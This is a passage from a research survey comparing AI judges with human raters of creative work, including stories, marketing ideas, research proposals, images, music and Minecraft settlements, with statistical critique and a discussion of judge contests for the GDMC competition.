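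Even after this filtering, upvotes reflect what one community enjoys. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated, and people upvote partly for social reasons. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline, and many of the losers felt dry or confusing. A quiet, sad story may therefore do worse on Reddit than with a literary jury, and a judge trained on upvotes will learn the same preference.

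A follow-up study tested the best reward model on different readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Forty-six crowd workers in the United States and Britain then compared the pairs, with 10 to 13 workers judging each one. They chose the story the reward model had ranked best 57 per cent of the time and the one it had ranked worst 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices matched the workers' no better than chance.

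The 57 per cent is not directly comparable with the 78 per cent on Reddit, because it counts individual readers' votes, while an upvote total combines many readers' votes. If readers had split 57 to 43 on every pair, a majority of eleven readers would have agreed with the reward model on about 71 per cent of pairs. But these pairs should have been easy for the reward model, since each contained the stories it scored highest and lowest out of 64. The comparison also puts Claude at a disadvantage, because the pairs were chosen using the reward model's scores, and Claude may have rated the two stories about the same.

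### Marketing ideas

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compares rankings of language models instead of rankings of single works. Sixteen models wrote three kinds of marketing copy for 100 brands: insights of under ten words, campaign ideas of under 50 words, and "wild ideas" meant to provoke discussion. Advertising and marketing professionals, 678 in all, made 11,012 anonymous comparisons. Three AI judges compared the same pairs in both orders, using three sets of instructions. The table shows Spearman's correlation between each judge's ranking of the sixteen models and the professionals' ranking, averaged over the three sets of instructions.

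| Judge | Wild ideas | Ideas | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Bhat and colleagues, who work for the company Springboards.ai, describe the correlations as typically no higher than 0.35 and advise against using AI judges to select or rank models. Sixteen of the 27 correlations are 0.35 or lower, but they range from 0.04 to 0.63. They are also imprecise because there are only sixteen generators, so a measured correlation of 0.35 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

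The human ranking was uncertain too. The professionals preferred the top model to the bottom one in only about 61 per cent of comparisons. Each task had about 3,700 votes, or roughly 460 per model, so each model's share of wins has a margin of error of almost five percentage points either way. Most models won between 45 and 55 per cent of the time against one another, so a second panel of professionals could easily have ranked many of them differently. This uncertainty limits how closely any AI judge can be expected to match the human ranking.

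Noise explains only part of the disagreement, because the AI judges also favored certain models. They often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals put it in the middle. One set of instructions rewarded a single clear idea in a simple structure, which may have suited o3's style. The Gemini judge also favored one of the Llama models.

### Stories by people and by machines

The marketing study used only machine-written entries, but *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) mixed 100 human stories from Reddit with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers, mostly Italian, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria without knowing who had written them. The AI judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, which scored one criterion at a time.

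| Criterion | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers rated the two groups of stories similarly, giving the AI stories significantly higher marks only for authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge favoured the AI stories on all eleven criteria. The bias is clearest for novelty, where the gap between the groups was 0.70 points in the judge's ratings and 0.15 in the readers'. For creativity the two gaps were about the same size, but the judge gave every AI story the maximum score of 5, so it could not have scored them higher.

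Llama 3.3 had written none of the stories, so the results show a preference for machine-written text in general. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but that term means a model's tendency to favour its own writing. A general preference for machine-written text matters most when people compete with machines, or when entrants use AI to differing degrees.

On the human stories alone, Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the readers' was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, so the readers' scores were noisy and even a perfect judge would have had a tau well below 1. The correlations were also low because the judge gave such high scores. Its average for creativity was 4.90, so if it used only 4s and 5s, nine in ten human stories got a 5, which leaves few differences to compare with the readers'.

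*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models, giving the human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and the machine ones 2.02. This reversal could come from the judge, the instructions, or the works, since the machine plots came from an earlier dataset whose creators had found them less varied and worse paced than the human ones. AI judges therefore don't always prefer AI writing, and each one should be tested for that preference.

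Lu and colleagues' judge scored the plots strictly, but it could tell the human ones from the machine ones. From the averages and spread of its scores, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen machine plot about 76 per cent of the time. The paper reports an accuracy of only 0.51, close to chance, because it counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Just three of the 300 plots passed, all of them human, so the judge classified 153 correctly.

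The researchers also made the unusual choice to label every human plot creative and every machine plot uncreative, so the test measures whether the judge can tell human plots from machine plots. When graduate students picked the more creative of two works, they agreed with these labels 73 per cent of the time.

### Short answers in clear levels

The highest figures come from *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, a 2025 conference paper by Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues. The alternative uses test is an old measure of creativity in which people think of new uses for an everyday object. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote five common, five creative and five highly creative uses for each of five objects: a fork, a wallet, a bar of soap, a cotton swab and a paperclip. The researchers obtained the highly creative uses by repeatedly prompting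 the models to do better. The same four models then judged all 300 answers.

The judges' orderings correlated with the expected order at between 0.77 and 0.97, with the highest correlation from Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it scored 60 answers at once. No model favoured its own answers. However, the expected order came from the prompts, not from human ratings. The researchers assumed that prompting for highly creative uses produces them, and relied on an earlier experiment that also used a language model as the judge. The correlations therefore show that AI judges can recover the level of creativity requested in a prompt and agree with one another, but not that people would agree with them.

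Several features of the design made the task easy:

- The levels are far apart. For the cotton swab, one common use was removing nail polish and one highly creative use was a miniature mop for a doll's house.
- A judge could get a perfect result by separating the three levels, whatever it thought of the differences within them.
- The researchers averaged the scores in groups of five answers, which removed much of the random error.
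- The prompt for highly creative answers defined creativity as unexpected but practical, and the judges' instructions used the same definition. The generators were therefore aiming at exactly what the judges would reward.

The answers were at most five words long, which also limits how much a polished style can sway the judge. But short works aren't always easy to judge. The marketing insights were under ten words and produced the lowest correlations in that study. Bhat and colleagues also gave their sixteen models a similar test, with questions such as how to reuse a bicycle inner tube. GPT-4o's originality scores correlated at only 0.33 with the professionals' ranking of the same models for marketing, so a model that invents clever uses for objects isn't necessarily the one that marketing professionals prefer.

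### Research proposals

A research proposal also has no answer key, at least until someone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI judges share experts' preferences among proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

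Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on 53 per cent of pairs, barely more than chance. To get a usable target, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with these preferences about 77 per cent of the time.

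The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, matched people 60 per cent of the time, and the other 18 models scored no better than chance. Even the 60 per cent is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 judges guessing independently on 92 pairs would be expected to get about 60 per cent right. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting to 60 per cent at its highest. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that the gain is real.

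Two faults explain part of the poor results. Reversing the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, though there were only 18 of these.

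The researchers' preferences may also partly explain the low scores. A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models used few words of reasoning and could not search the web. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that 17 per cent of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23 per cent came from different predictions of how experiments would turn out, which only running them could settle.

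AI judges also agree only weakly with reviewers on research papers. Lu and colleagues compared 513 papers that a machine learning conference accepted with 513 that it rejected, grouping them by soundness and presentation so that the accepted and rejected papers would differ mainly in originality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the accepted and rejected papers almost identical average scores, 2.84 and 2.85. Its scores for a paper's contribution correlated with the reviewers' at 0.16, and the best model tested, GPT-4o, reached 0.23. The models read only the introductions, and the grouping removed the most visible differences between papers.

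In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned conference submissions back into 1,099 proposals and labelled each with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Current models were persistently too optimistic about the proposals. Scoring every work too high or too low by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. But overly high scores do harm when a laboratory uses them to decide which proposals to fund, or when so many works get the top mark that the judge can't separate them.

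Two other tests from late 2026 account for unstable verdicts in their scoring. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks 14 current models 502 questions about choices in research and engineering, each with two possible answers, and gives credit only if a model picks the right answer in both orders. Random guessing would score 25 per cent instead of 50. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 recent papers. It doesn't treat a paper's authors as correct, and it distinguishes a model that consistently disagrees with them from one whose choice is unstable. That distinction would be useful for stories too.

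### Why the results differ

If the scores follow a normal distribution, any correlation can be converted into the rough share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order. This puts the studies on approximately the same scale, where 50 per cent is chance.

| Study | What the judge ordered | Target | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Rabeyah and colleagues | Averages of five short answers | Level the prompt asked for | 79–93% |
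| Fein and colleagues | Single stories | Upvotes | 58–73% prompted, 78% trained |
| Lu and colleagues | Single film plots | Human or machine author | 76% |
| Bhat and colleagues | Sixteen generators | Marketing professionals | 51–72% |
| Tutone and colleagues | Single human stories | Volunteer readers | 51–66% |
| Baig and colleagues | Single proposals | Safety researchers | 41–60% |

On this scale, the studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. A correlation of 0.63 with the marketing professionals corresponds to about 72 per cent, close to the figure for the best prompted judge on Reddit stories. The two highest rows for prompted judges are also the only two where the target did not come from people rating the works.

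A wide gap in quality should be easier to judge than a narrow one, and Baig and colleagues tested this with people. When they kept only proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, other researchers' agreement rose from 68 to 83 per cent for proposals answering the same question, and from 64 to 79 per cent for those answering different questions. For AI judges, the closest test is the experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which every judge did poorly on systems of similar ability. The marketing and alternative-uses studies also suggest that narrow gaps make judging harder, but neither varied the gap while keeping the rest of the design fixed. Narrow gaps can't be the only cause of poor judging, because the pairs in *TASTE* had a wide gap by design and the models still did far worse than people.

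Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested most directly how the criterion affects agreement between AI judges and people, because they changed only the criterion and kept the works, the people and the judges the same. Five people rated 200 short literary texts in Persian, half by human authors and half by GPT-3.5. Seven AI judges, the newest of them GPT-5, answered the same questionnaire. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the AI judges and the people.

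| Criterion | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity overall | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Low agreement on attractiveness could mean that the five people disagreed with one another, which would limit how well any judge could match them. But their average attractiveness scores correlated at 0.56 with their originality scores, so they probably weren't just noise. Tutone and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the most agreement on elaboration and almost none on surprise. Even the higher levels of agreement don't require much literary understanding. Modarres and colleagues matched or beat the best prompted judge on originality, elaboration and fluency with simple formulas, such as one measuring the variety of words in a text.

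For GDMC, this suggests that an AI judge would match the panel more closely on adaptability or functionality than on evocative narrative. None of these studies tested this, and the result may not carry over because settlements are very different from Persian sentences.

The studies only suggest how much the choice of human judges matters. In the marketing study, American professionals favoured o3, while Australian and British ones tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. An AI judge that ranks o3 first therefore looks better or worse depending on who is on the panel. A proper test would have an AI judge and two groups of people, such as novelists and Reddit users, assess the same stories, then compare the judge with each group separately.

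**Training and prompting.** *LitBench* compares the two directly, and its trained judge beat the best prompted one by five points. Some of that gain may come from learning Reddit's taste, but the follow-up with new readers suggests that some of it carries over. Putting a few examples in the prompt is a poor substitute for training. It generally lowered agreement with people in *CLIN*, and in *TASTE* it helped some models and hurt others. The explanations from the models in *TASTE* showed that they had often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training needs far more human judgments than most contests have. GDMC's rounds in 2018, 2020 and 2024 produced twenty entries in total, while *LitBench*'s training set has more than 50,000 stories.

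Larger prompted models did better on *LitBench*, so current models might do better still, but none of the story studies used a judge newer than GPT-5. Baig and colleagues did test newer models on research proposals, but only Fable 5 scored above chance.

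## How well AI judges match people on images, music and game worlds

A language model can read a story directly, but a program judging a settlement, a song or a video first has to turn it into something it can process, such as block counts, a few screenshots or measurements of a sound. Researchers trying to predict GDMC's scores began with counts.

### Predicting GDMC scores by formula

In 2021, Hervé and Salge tested whether formulas could predict the scores of GDMC's human judges. The contest had received 18 entries by then, but two had scored zero and six did not work with the researchers' software, which left ten generators. The researchers ran each one at the same 20 places on a new map, but two crashed, one after 12 settlements and the other after 6. They calculated 14 measurements for every settlement, averaged them for each generator, and correlated the averages with the judges' scores.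 The table gives Spearman's correlation for six of the measurements.

| Measurement | Overall | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of placed blocks with a use, such as beds and chests | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Share that provide food | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Share that give light | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
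| Number of different block types | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Entropy (how hard the next block is to predict) | 0.22 | −0.14 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Average size of level areas | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.29 |

Five correlations had a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a correlation that strong would occur less than 1% of the time if the formula and the score were unrelated. Functional blocks and food each correlated with both the overall score and functionality, and the number of block types correlated with narrative. No correlation with adaptability or aesthetics met that threshold. But with only ten generators, a correlation must be nearly 0.8 to meet it, and functional blocks correlated with adaptability at 0.75, so the formulas may still capture something about these two criteria.

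The five results are weak evidence because the researchers ran 70 tests, comparing each of 14 measurements with each of five scores. If no measurement were related to any score, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 50% chance of at least one p-value below 0.01. Five would be unusual, but the tests are not independent. Generators that placed many functional blocks also tended to provide food, and functionality makes up a quarter of the overall score, so four of the five results are nearly the same finding. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0007 here. The smallest p-value in the study was 0.002, so none of the results meets the corrected threshold.

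The correlation of 0.84 is also imprecise. With ten generators, its approximate 95 per cent interval would run from 0.41 to 0.96 even if the researchers had chosen functional blocks in advance. Picking the strongest of many correlations also tends to exaggerate it. GDMC's organisers could easily check the result by measuring functional blocks in later entries and seeing whether they predict those entries' scores too.

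A builder could easily exploit this formula. Suppose 50 of a village's 5,000 placed blocks are functional, a share of 1 per cent. Burying 500 chests under the village raises the share to 10 per cent without changing anything a visitor would see. Deleting the houses and leaving 50 beds in a field raises it to 100 per cent. Hervé and Salge made a similar point about covering a settlement in lights or using every type of block. In Super Mario, a program can play a level to check that it can be finished, and a formula can then rank the levels that pass. The researchers did not know what the equivalent check for a settlement would be.

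More sophisticated judges have the same weakness. *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026) adjusted speech recordings to raise their scores from several programs that predict listeners' ratings. The scores improved, but the quality listeners perceived did not.

### Images

AI judges of images include small scoring models such as CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, and vision-language models, which take pictures and written instructions together. In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds on pairs of images in which one had a definite fault. To test judgements of image quality, they blurred a normal picture or had software redraw a hand or a face badly. To test whether judges notice a mismatch with the prompt, they chose pairs in which one image got a detail wrong, such as the colour or number of objects, and had people check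 the pairs.

GPT-4o was the best judge on average. The small scoring models beat the open vision-language models at spotting poor quality and mismatches with the prompt, while the vision-language models were better at recognising unsafe images. Vision-language judges were also more accurate when they rated images in words than in numbers.

A judge's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers treated ties. An early version of CLIP was right on 59.5 per cent of the prompt-matching pairs when the researchers excluded near-equal scores, and on 38.1 per cent when they included them.

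One image in each pair is plainly better, so a perfect judge would get every pair right. This makes the test easy to interpret, but a judge that can detect a six-fingered hand may still be poor at choosing the more beautiful of two good pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained copies of an image generator on feedback from different judges and asked people to rank the pictures each copy produced. The human rankings differed slightly from the judges' accuracy scores but followed the same general trend.

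Newer judges agree closely with people on questions with checkable answers. In *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether generated images get facts about the world right, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the same answer as people to 94.5 per cent of questions, with a kappa of 0.82. Repeating the test and trying other judges gave kappas of 0.71 to 0.75, so the first figure may be a little high. No image generator moved more than two places in the ranking, whichever judge the researchers used.

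Agreement is lower when a judge gives an overall score. Gemini 3 Pro's scores in *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of images made from several reference pictures, had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.59 with human scores. *MDMR-Bench* also compared four AI judges with one another, and they agreed much more when they answered a checklist than when they gave scores. A checklist leaves less room for interpretation, but the judges could still all misread the same item.

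AI judges come closest to people when they rank whole generators. In *LMM4LMM* (2025), a judge trained on human ratings ranked image generators almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. The generators were easy to tell apart, which made a high correlation easier to reach. For visual quality alone, an existing general-purpose quality measure correlated with the human ranking at 0.978, almost the same as the trained judge's 0.979.

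*WeGenBench* (2026) reports how well the same AI judge matched people on rankings of generators and on single pairs of images. The judge's ranking of generators by how well their images matched the prompt had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking. On single pairs, the judge scored 0.75 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

### Play in Minecraft

The highest published figure for an AI judge in Minecraft is 91.5 per cent "alignment with human ratings", but the judge assessed players instead of settlements. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents Minecraft Universe, a collection of 3,452 tasks for AI agents, such as hunting a sheep or building a snow golem. The judge, GPT-4o, first writes criteria for the task, then looks at every 30th frame of a video of the attempt and rates the attempt on six criteria, from very poor to excellent.

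To check GPT-4o as a judge, the researchers collected 500 videos of people and AI agents attempting 60 tasks. Twenty expert players compared pairs of videos of the same task and chose one of four answers: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The researchers kept only the 236 pairs for which a player picked a winner, and tested whether GPT-4o's scores also ranked that video higher.

The 91.5 is an average of F1 scores, which is not the same as the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the players agreed. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of the judge's picks that are right, with recall (*R*), the share of the right answers that it finds:

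F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a judge picks video A in ten pairs and is right about nine of them, but people preferred A in twelve, then *P* is 0.90, *R* is 0.75 and F1 is 0.82. Zheng and colleagues multiply F1 by 100 and average it over their six criteria. They also had players rate single videos and correlated those ratings with the judge's.

| Criterion | F1 on pairs with a winner | Correlation with ratings |
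|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 84 | 0.78 |
| Control of actions | 96 | 0.76 |
| Efficiency | 92 | 0.75 |
| Use of materials | 91 | 0.70 |
| Noticing and fixing errors | 86 | 0.68 |
| Creativity | 100 | 0.63 |

Creativity has the highest F1 and the lowest correlation. Leaving out ties is the likely reason, since it removes the pairs people find hard to separate. Mixing human players with AI agents probably also made many of the remaining pairs easy. The correlations are a better guide to ordinary cases, and they are still good. Two human players' judgments correlated at 0.83 on task progress and 0.69 on creativity, so GPT-4o was only slightly worse than another player would have been.

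This is somewhat encouraging for GDMC's organisers, because an old general-purpose model could follow what was happening in Minecraft. But whether an agent has built a snow golem is much easier to check than whether a town conveys a story.

### Agreement between two models

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, measured how often two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, agreed when judging 3D models generated from a single photograph. They used no human scores. For each of 60 objects they prepared four versions, one from each of two generators and a copy of each with parts of the surface missing. The judges compared rendered images of the versions and chose the same one in 83 per cent of 120 pairs, for a kappa of 0.66.

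The researchers discarded the verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two versions, about 26 per cent of the total. This precaution probably removes the hardest pairs, so agreement over all pairs would be lower. Among the pairs they kept, agreement ranged from 97 per cent where the damage was obvious to 72 per cent where it was unclear which version was better. A companion study, *Judging to Improve* (2026), found that Qwen2.5-VL chose purely by position when shown seven images at once.

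Disagreement between two models limits their average accuracy, because only one of them can match the human preference on each pair where they differ. If they disagree on 17 per cent of pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed 83 + 17/2 = 91.5 per cent. If they were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 91 per cent of the time. But they could be far less accurate if they share mistakes, as different companies' models often do.

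One generator in the study, Stable Fast 3D, makes objects with open surfaces, so missing pieces barely showed in the images. When the two models compared intact and damaged versions of these objects, they agreed with each other on 82 per cent of pairs, yet the judge preferred the intact version only 40 per cent of the time. People might have missed the damage too if they had seen only those images. Asaria and colleagues did not compare either model with people, and they describe their result as consistency between models. A kappa of 0.66 is therefore evidence that the verdicts depend little on which of these two models gives them, but not that people would agree with those verdicts.

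### Contests for judges

A contest between AI judges, like the one Thawonmas proposed for Minecraft, needs human scores that the entrants cannot see. Organisers usually publish some scores for training, keep the rest hidden, and rank the entries by how well they predict the hidden scores. Researchers already run contests like this for music, speech, images, video and translation.

**Music and speech.** *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with a track for generated music, which used 2,748 clips from 31 music generators. Five raters from a pool of 14 conservatory teachers and advanced students scored each clip from 1 to 5 for musical quality and for how well it matched the prompt. The organisers repeated some clips to check that the raters were consistent.

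The main score was Spearman's correlation between the predicted and human rankings of the generators, because the organisers mainly wanted to know which generators were better. Nine teams took part. One reached 0.965 for musical quality and 0.902 for matching the prompt, and the winner, ASTAR-NTU, scored higher on both. ASTAR-NTU combined nine models built on MuQ, a network already trained on large amounts of music. Specialised training seems to matter. According to *MuQ-Eval* (2026), scores from a general audio judge made by Meta correlated at only 0.20 with people's preferences for generated music.

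The organisers split the clips at random, so nearly every generator in the test had also appeared in the training data. Entrants had about 62 training clips per generator, with five ratings each. A program could therefore do well by recognising which generator had made a clip and predicting that generator's usual score, but such a program would be useless for ranking a new generator.

The song contest run by Ma and colleagues guards against this. Its harder test set, which counts for 80 per cent of the result, includes songs from six generators that are missing from the training data and five that are in it. The score averages four measures: three kinds of correlation, and accuracy at picking out the best songs. The winning team, Hachimi, scored 0.575. The organisers' baseline scored 0.510 and beat 14 of the 18 entries. The team LeVo had the highest Pearson correlation, at 0.706, but did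 badly at identifying the best songs and finished behind six other teams.

In 2026 the AudioMOS organisers returned to speech, after researchers told them that the main problems in that area were still unsolved. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* that 18 teams entered. In one track, programs judged recordings that six systems had cleaned of noise, and each recording had about eight human ratings. The best correlation with human judgments was 0.779 for single recordings but 0.487 for comparisons of two. Entrants predicted which recording listeners preferred more accurately when the listeners had heard a larger difference. In another track, on judging emotion in speech, most of the entrants' programs beat Gemini 3 Flash, which the organisers had given the same instructions as the listeners.

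**Images and video.** NTIRE, a yearly workshop on image processing, has held contests for judges of AI-generated content since 2024. *NTIRE 2025 XGC Quality Assessment Challenge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 34,029 two-second videos from 11 generators. Each team's score was the average of its Spearman and Pearson correlations with human scores for individual videos. Six teams completed the track for AI-generated video, and the winner, SLCV, scored 0.66, compared with 0.52 for the best existing method. SLCV also won the track for videos made by people, with 0.87. AI-generated videos may be harder to judge, but their human scores may also have been noisier, which would limit how high any judge could score.

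A companion contest, the *NTIRE 2025 challenge on Text to Image Generation Model Quality Assessment*, had 371 registered participants in its track on how well images match their prompts, but only 12 teams submitted final models. The winner, described in *Instruction-augmented Multimodal Alignment for Image-Text and Element Matching* (2025), was a vision-language model further trained on human scores. The latest edition is the X-AIGC Quality Assessment Challenge, which *The Eleventh NTIRE 2026 Efficient Super-Resolution Challenge Report* (2026) lists among that year's contests.

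**Translation.** The closest model for GDMC is the metrics task at the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has run for well over a decade. WMT also holds a contest for translation programs, and the metrics task uses the entries as test material, so it covers new generators every year. Experts mark the errors in each translation and how serious they are, and the programs competing as judges try to reproduce the resulting scores. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports that the 2024 data had 21 to 26 translation systems and 722 to 998 passages for each of several language pairs. The 2023 data include two extra rounds of expert marking, which researchers can use to estimate the ceiling.

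Since 2024 the task has scored rankings by soft pairwise accuracy, which takes account of how sure people are. For each pair of generators, the judge earns

1 − |*p* − *q*|

where *p* is the statistical confidence, based on human scores, that the first generator is better, and *q* is the same figure based on the judge's scores. Suppose the human scores give 60 per cent confidence that one settlement generator beats another, and the judge's give 45 per cent. Plain pairwise accuracy would count this as a complete failure, but the soft version awards 0.85. If people were 99 per cent confident and the judge's figure was 30 per cent, it would earn only 0.31. This rule would suit GDMC, where a few tenths of a point can separate neighbouring entries.

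*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) lists the organisers' yearly reports, whose titles summarise the main results. The 2022 report advised people to "stop using BLEU" because neural networks trained to judge translations were better and more robust. The 2025 report concludes that "linguistic diversity is challenging and references still help". Translation judges therefore still benefit from seeing a human translation, but a judge of settlements has no equivalent reference.

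WMT has not let these judges decide its translation contest. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, released an automatic ranking early to help entrants write their papers. They warned that it might favour systems that use an automatic judge to choose among their own candidate translations, and said that the more reliable human ranking would replace it.

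### Whether GDMC could hold one

GDMC has human judges and new generators every year, but too few of both for a contest on this scale. With five entries, as in 2024, an AI judge that agreed with the human judges on eight of the ten pairs would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the organisers could not confidently name the best AI judge after a single year. Five such years would reduce the margin to about 11 points at best.

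There is also too little data to train one. GDMC's judges score each generator as a whole, so nobody has scored the settlements separately. The organisers could rerun old generators and collect new scores. Hervé and Salge's ten generators produced 178 settlements, and five human scores for each would take 890 visits. At ten minutes a visit, that is about 148 hours, or more than 18 for each member of a panel of eight.

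Even then, the scores would cover only ten generators, which a judge could learn to recognise. One of Hervé and Salge's formulas, which compares a settlement's blocks with the materials available nearby, was enough to tell all ten apart. A judge trained on these settlements might learn that a massive quarry means David Mason's generator, and predict that generator's usual score. The organisers would therefore have to put all of a generator's settlements in either the training set or the test set.

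A more realistic contest would ask for judges that need little or no GDMC data, such as vision-language models with written instructions. Entrants could practise on past settlements and submit their judges before the year's generators were public. The organisers would run every judge on the new settlements, compare its ranking with the panel's, and combine the results over several years. They should also withhold the judges from people entering generators, so that no one can tune a generator to them. The share of functional blocks, such as beds and chests, would make a good baseline, since a useful AI judge should beat it.

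## Coverage when judges inspect unequal amounts of the work

Ruck Thawonmas suspected that GDMC's judges spent unequal time on the task after watching YouTube videos that some of them had posted of their 2020 judging. The organisers encourage judges to walk through the settlements but, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge, can't check whether they do. Michael Cook, one of the judges, wrote that he spends a lot of time flying around. From the air, it is easy to miss underground chambers and furnished interiors, two things that impressed Thawonmas that year.

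Coverage is the share of a work, or of a generator's output, that a judge has inspected. A judge who never goes underground has missed part of a settlement, which a longer visit could fix. A panel that sees a generator's output on only three maps has incomplete coverage of the generator, even if every judge inspects every room, and only seeing more settlements could fix that.

### Unseen parts of a settlement

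The simplest way to add coverage to the earlier formula for a judge's score is to replace the quality of the work with the quality of the sites the judge has seen.

Suppose a settlement has 20 sites. Nineteen are ordinary houses worth 4 points each, and one is a fine hall worth 9. Two judges with identical taste visit it. One looks at 5 random sites and the other at 15, so their chances of finding the hall are 25 and 75 per cent. The chance that exactly one of them finds it is

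(0.25 × 0.25) + (0.75 × 0.75) = 0.625

The first product is the chance that only the brief judge finds the hall, and the second is the chance that only the thorough judge finds it. So in 62.5 per cent of cases, only one judge has seen the settlement's best feature, and the two judges' scores will differ even though their tastes are the same.

How much this matters depends on how judges combine what they see.

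| | 5 sites seen | 15 sites seen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the sites, hall found | 5.00 | 4.33 |
| Average of the sites, hall missed | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Expected score, judging by the average site | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Expected score, judging by the best site | 5.25 | 7.75 |

If judges average the sites, low coverage adds noise but no bias. Both judges' expected score is 4.25, the true average of all 20 sites, but the brief judge's score typically misses it by 0.43 points and the thorough judge's by 0.14. If judges remember a settlement by its best site, the brief judge will tend to score it 2.5 points lower. Missing a fault, such as a burning house, can bias the score upward instead, because small mistakes can ruin the whole impression of a village, as Mike Preuss and Hagen Fischer wrote after judging together.

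A larger panel averages out random, independent gaps like these, but it can't correct for something that every judge misses, such as an underground hall with no visible entrance.

To measure coverage, the organisers would need logs of where each judge went and a way to work out what was visible from there. *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (Hervé and Salge, 2022) describes a program that can work out what was visible. It computes isovists, the term architects use for everything visible from a given point. For any spot where a player can stand, the program traces lines of sight up to 256 blocks long and lists the blocks they reach. Combining these lists along a judge's route would show which of the settlement's blocks the judge could have seen.

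That figure would be an upper limit, because the program checks every direction at once and treats doors as transparent in case a player opens them. A judge who walked past a closed house would therefore get credit for part of its interior. Blocks also differ in importance. A city wall can contain more blocks than all the buildings inside it, so a judge could cover 95 per cent of the blocks and still miss the hall. Counting sites avoids this, but someone has to decide what counts as a site.

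### When a poor first impression ends the visit

The model so far assumes that the length of a visit doesn't depend on the settlement. In practice, a judge with ten more entries to see may leave a disappointing settlement early, in which case the score affects coverage as well as depending on it.

An uneven settlement might have a true quality of 5. The first half a judge sees looks like a 3 or a 7 with equal probability, depending on where the judge arrives, and so does the second half. A patient judge sees both halves and averages them, while an impatient judge leaves after the first half if it looks like a 3.

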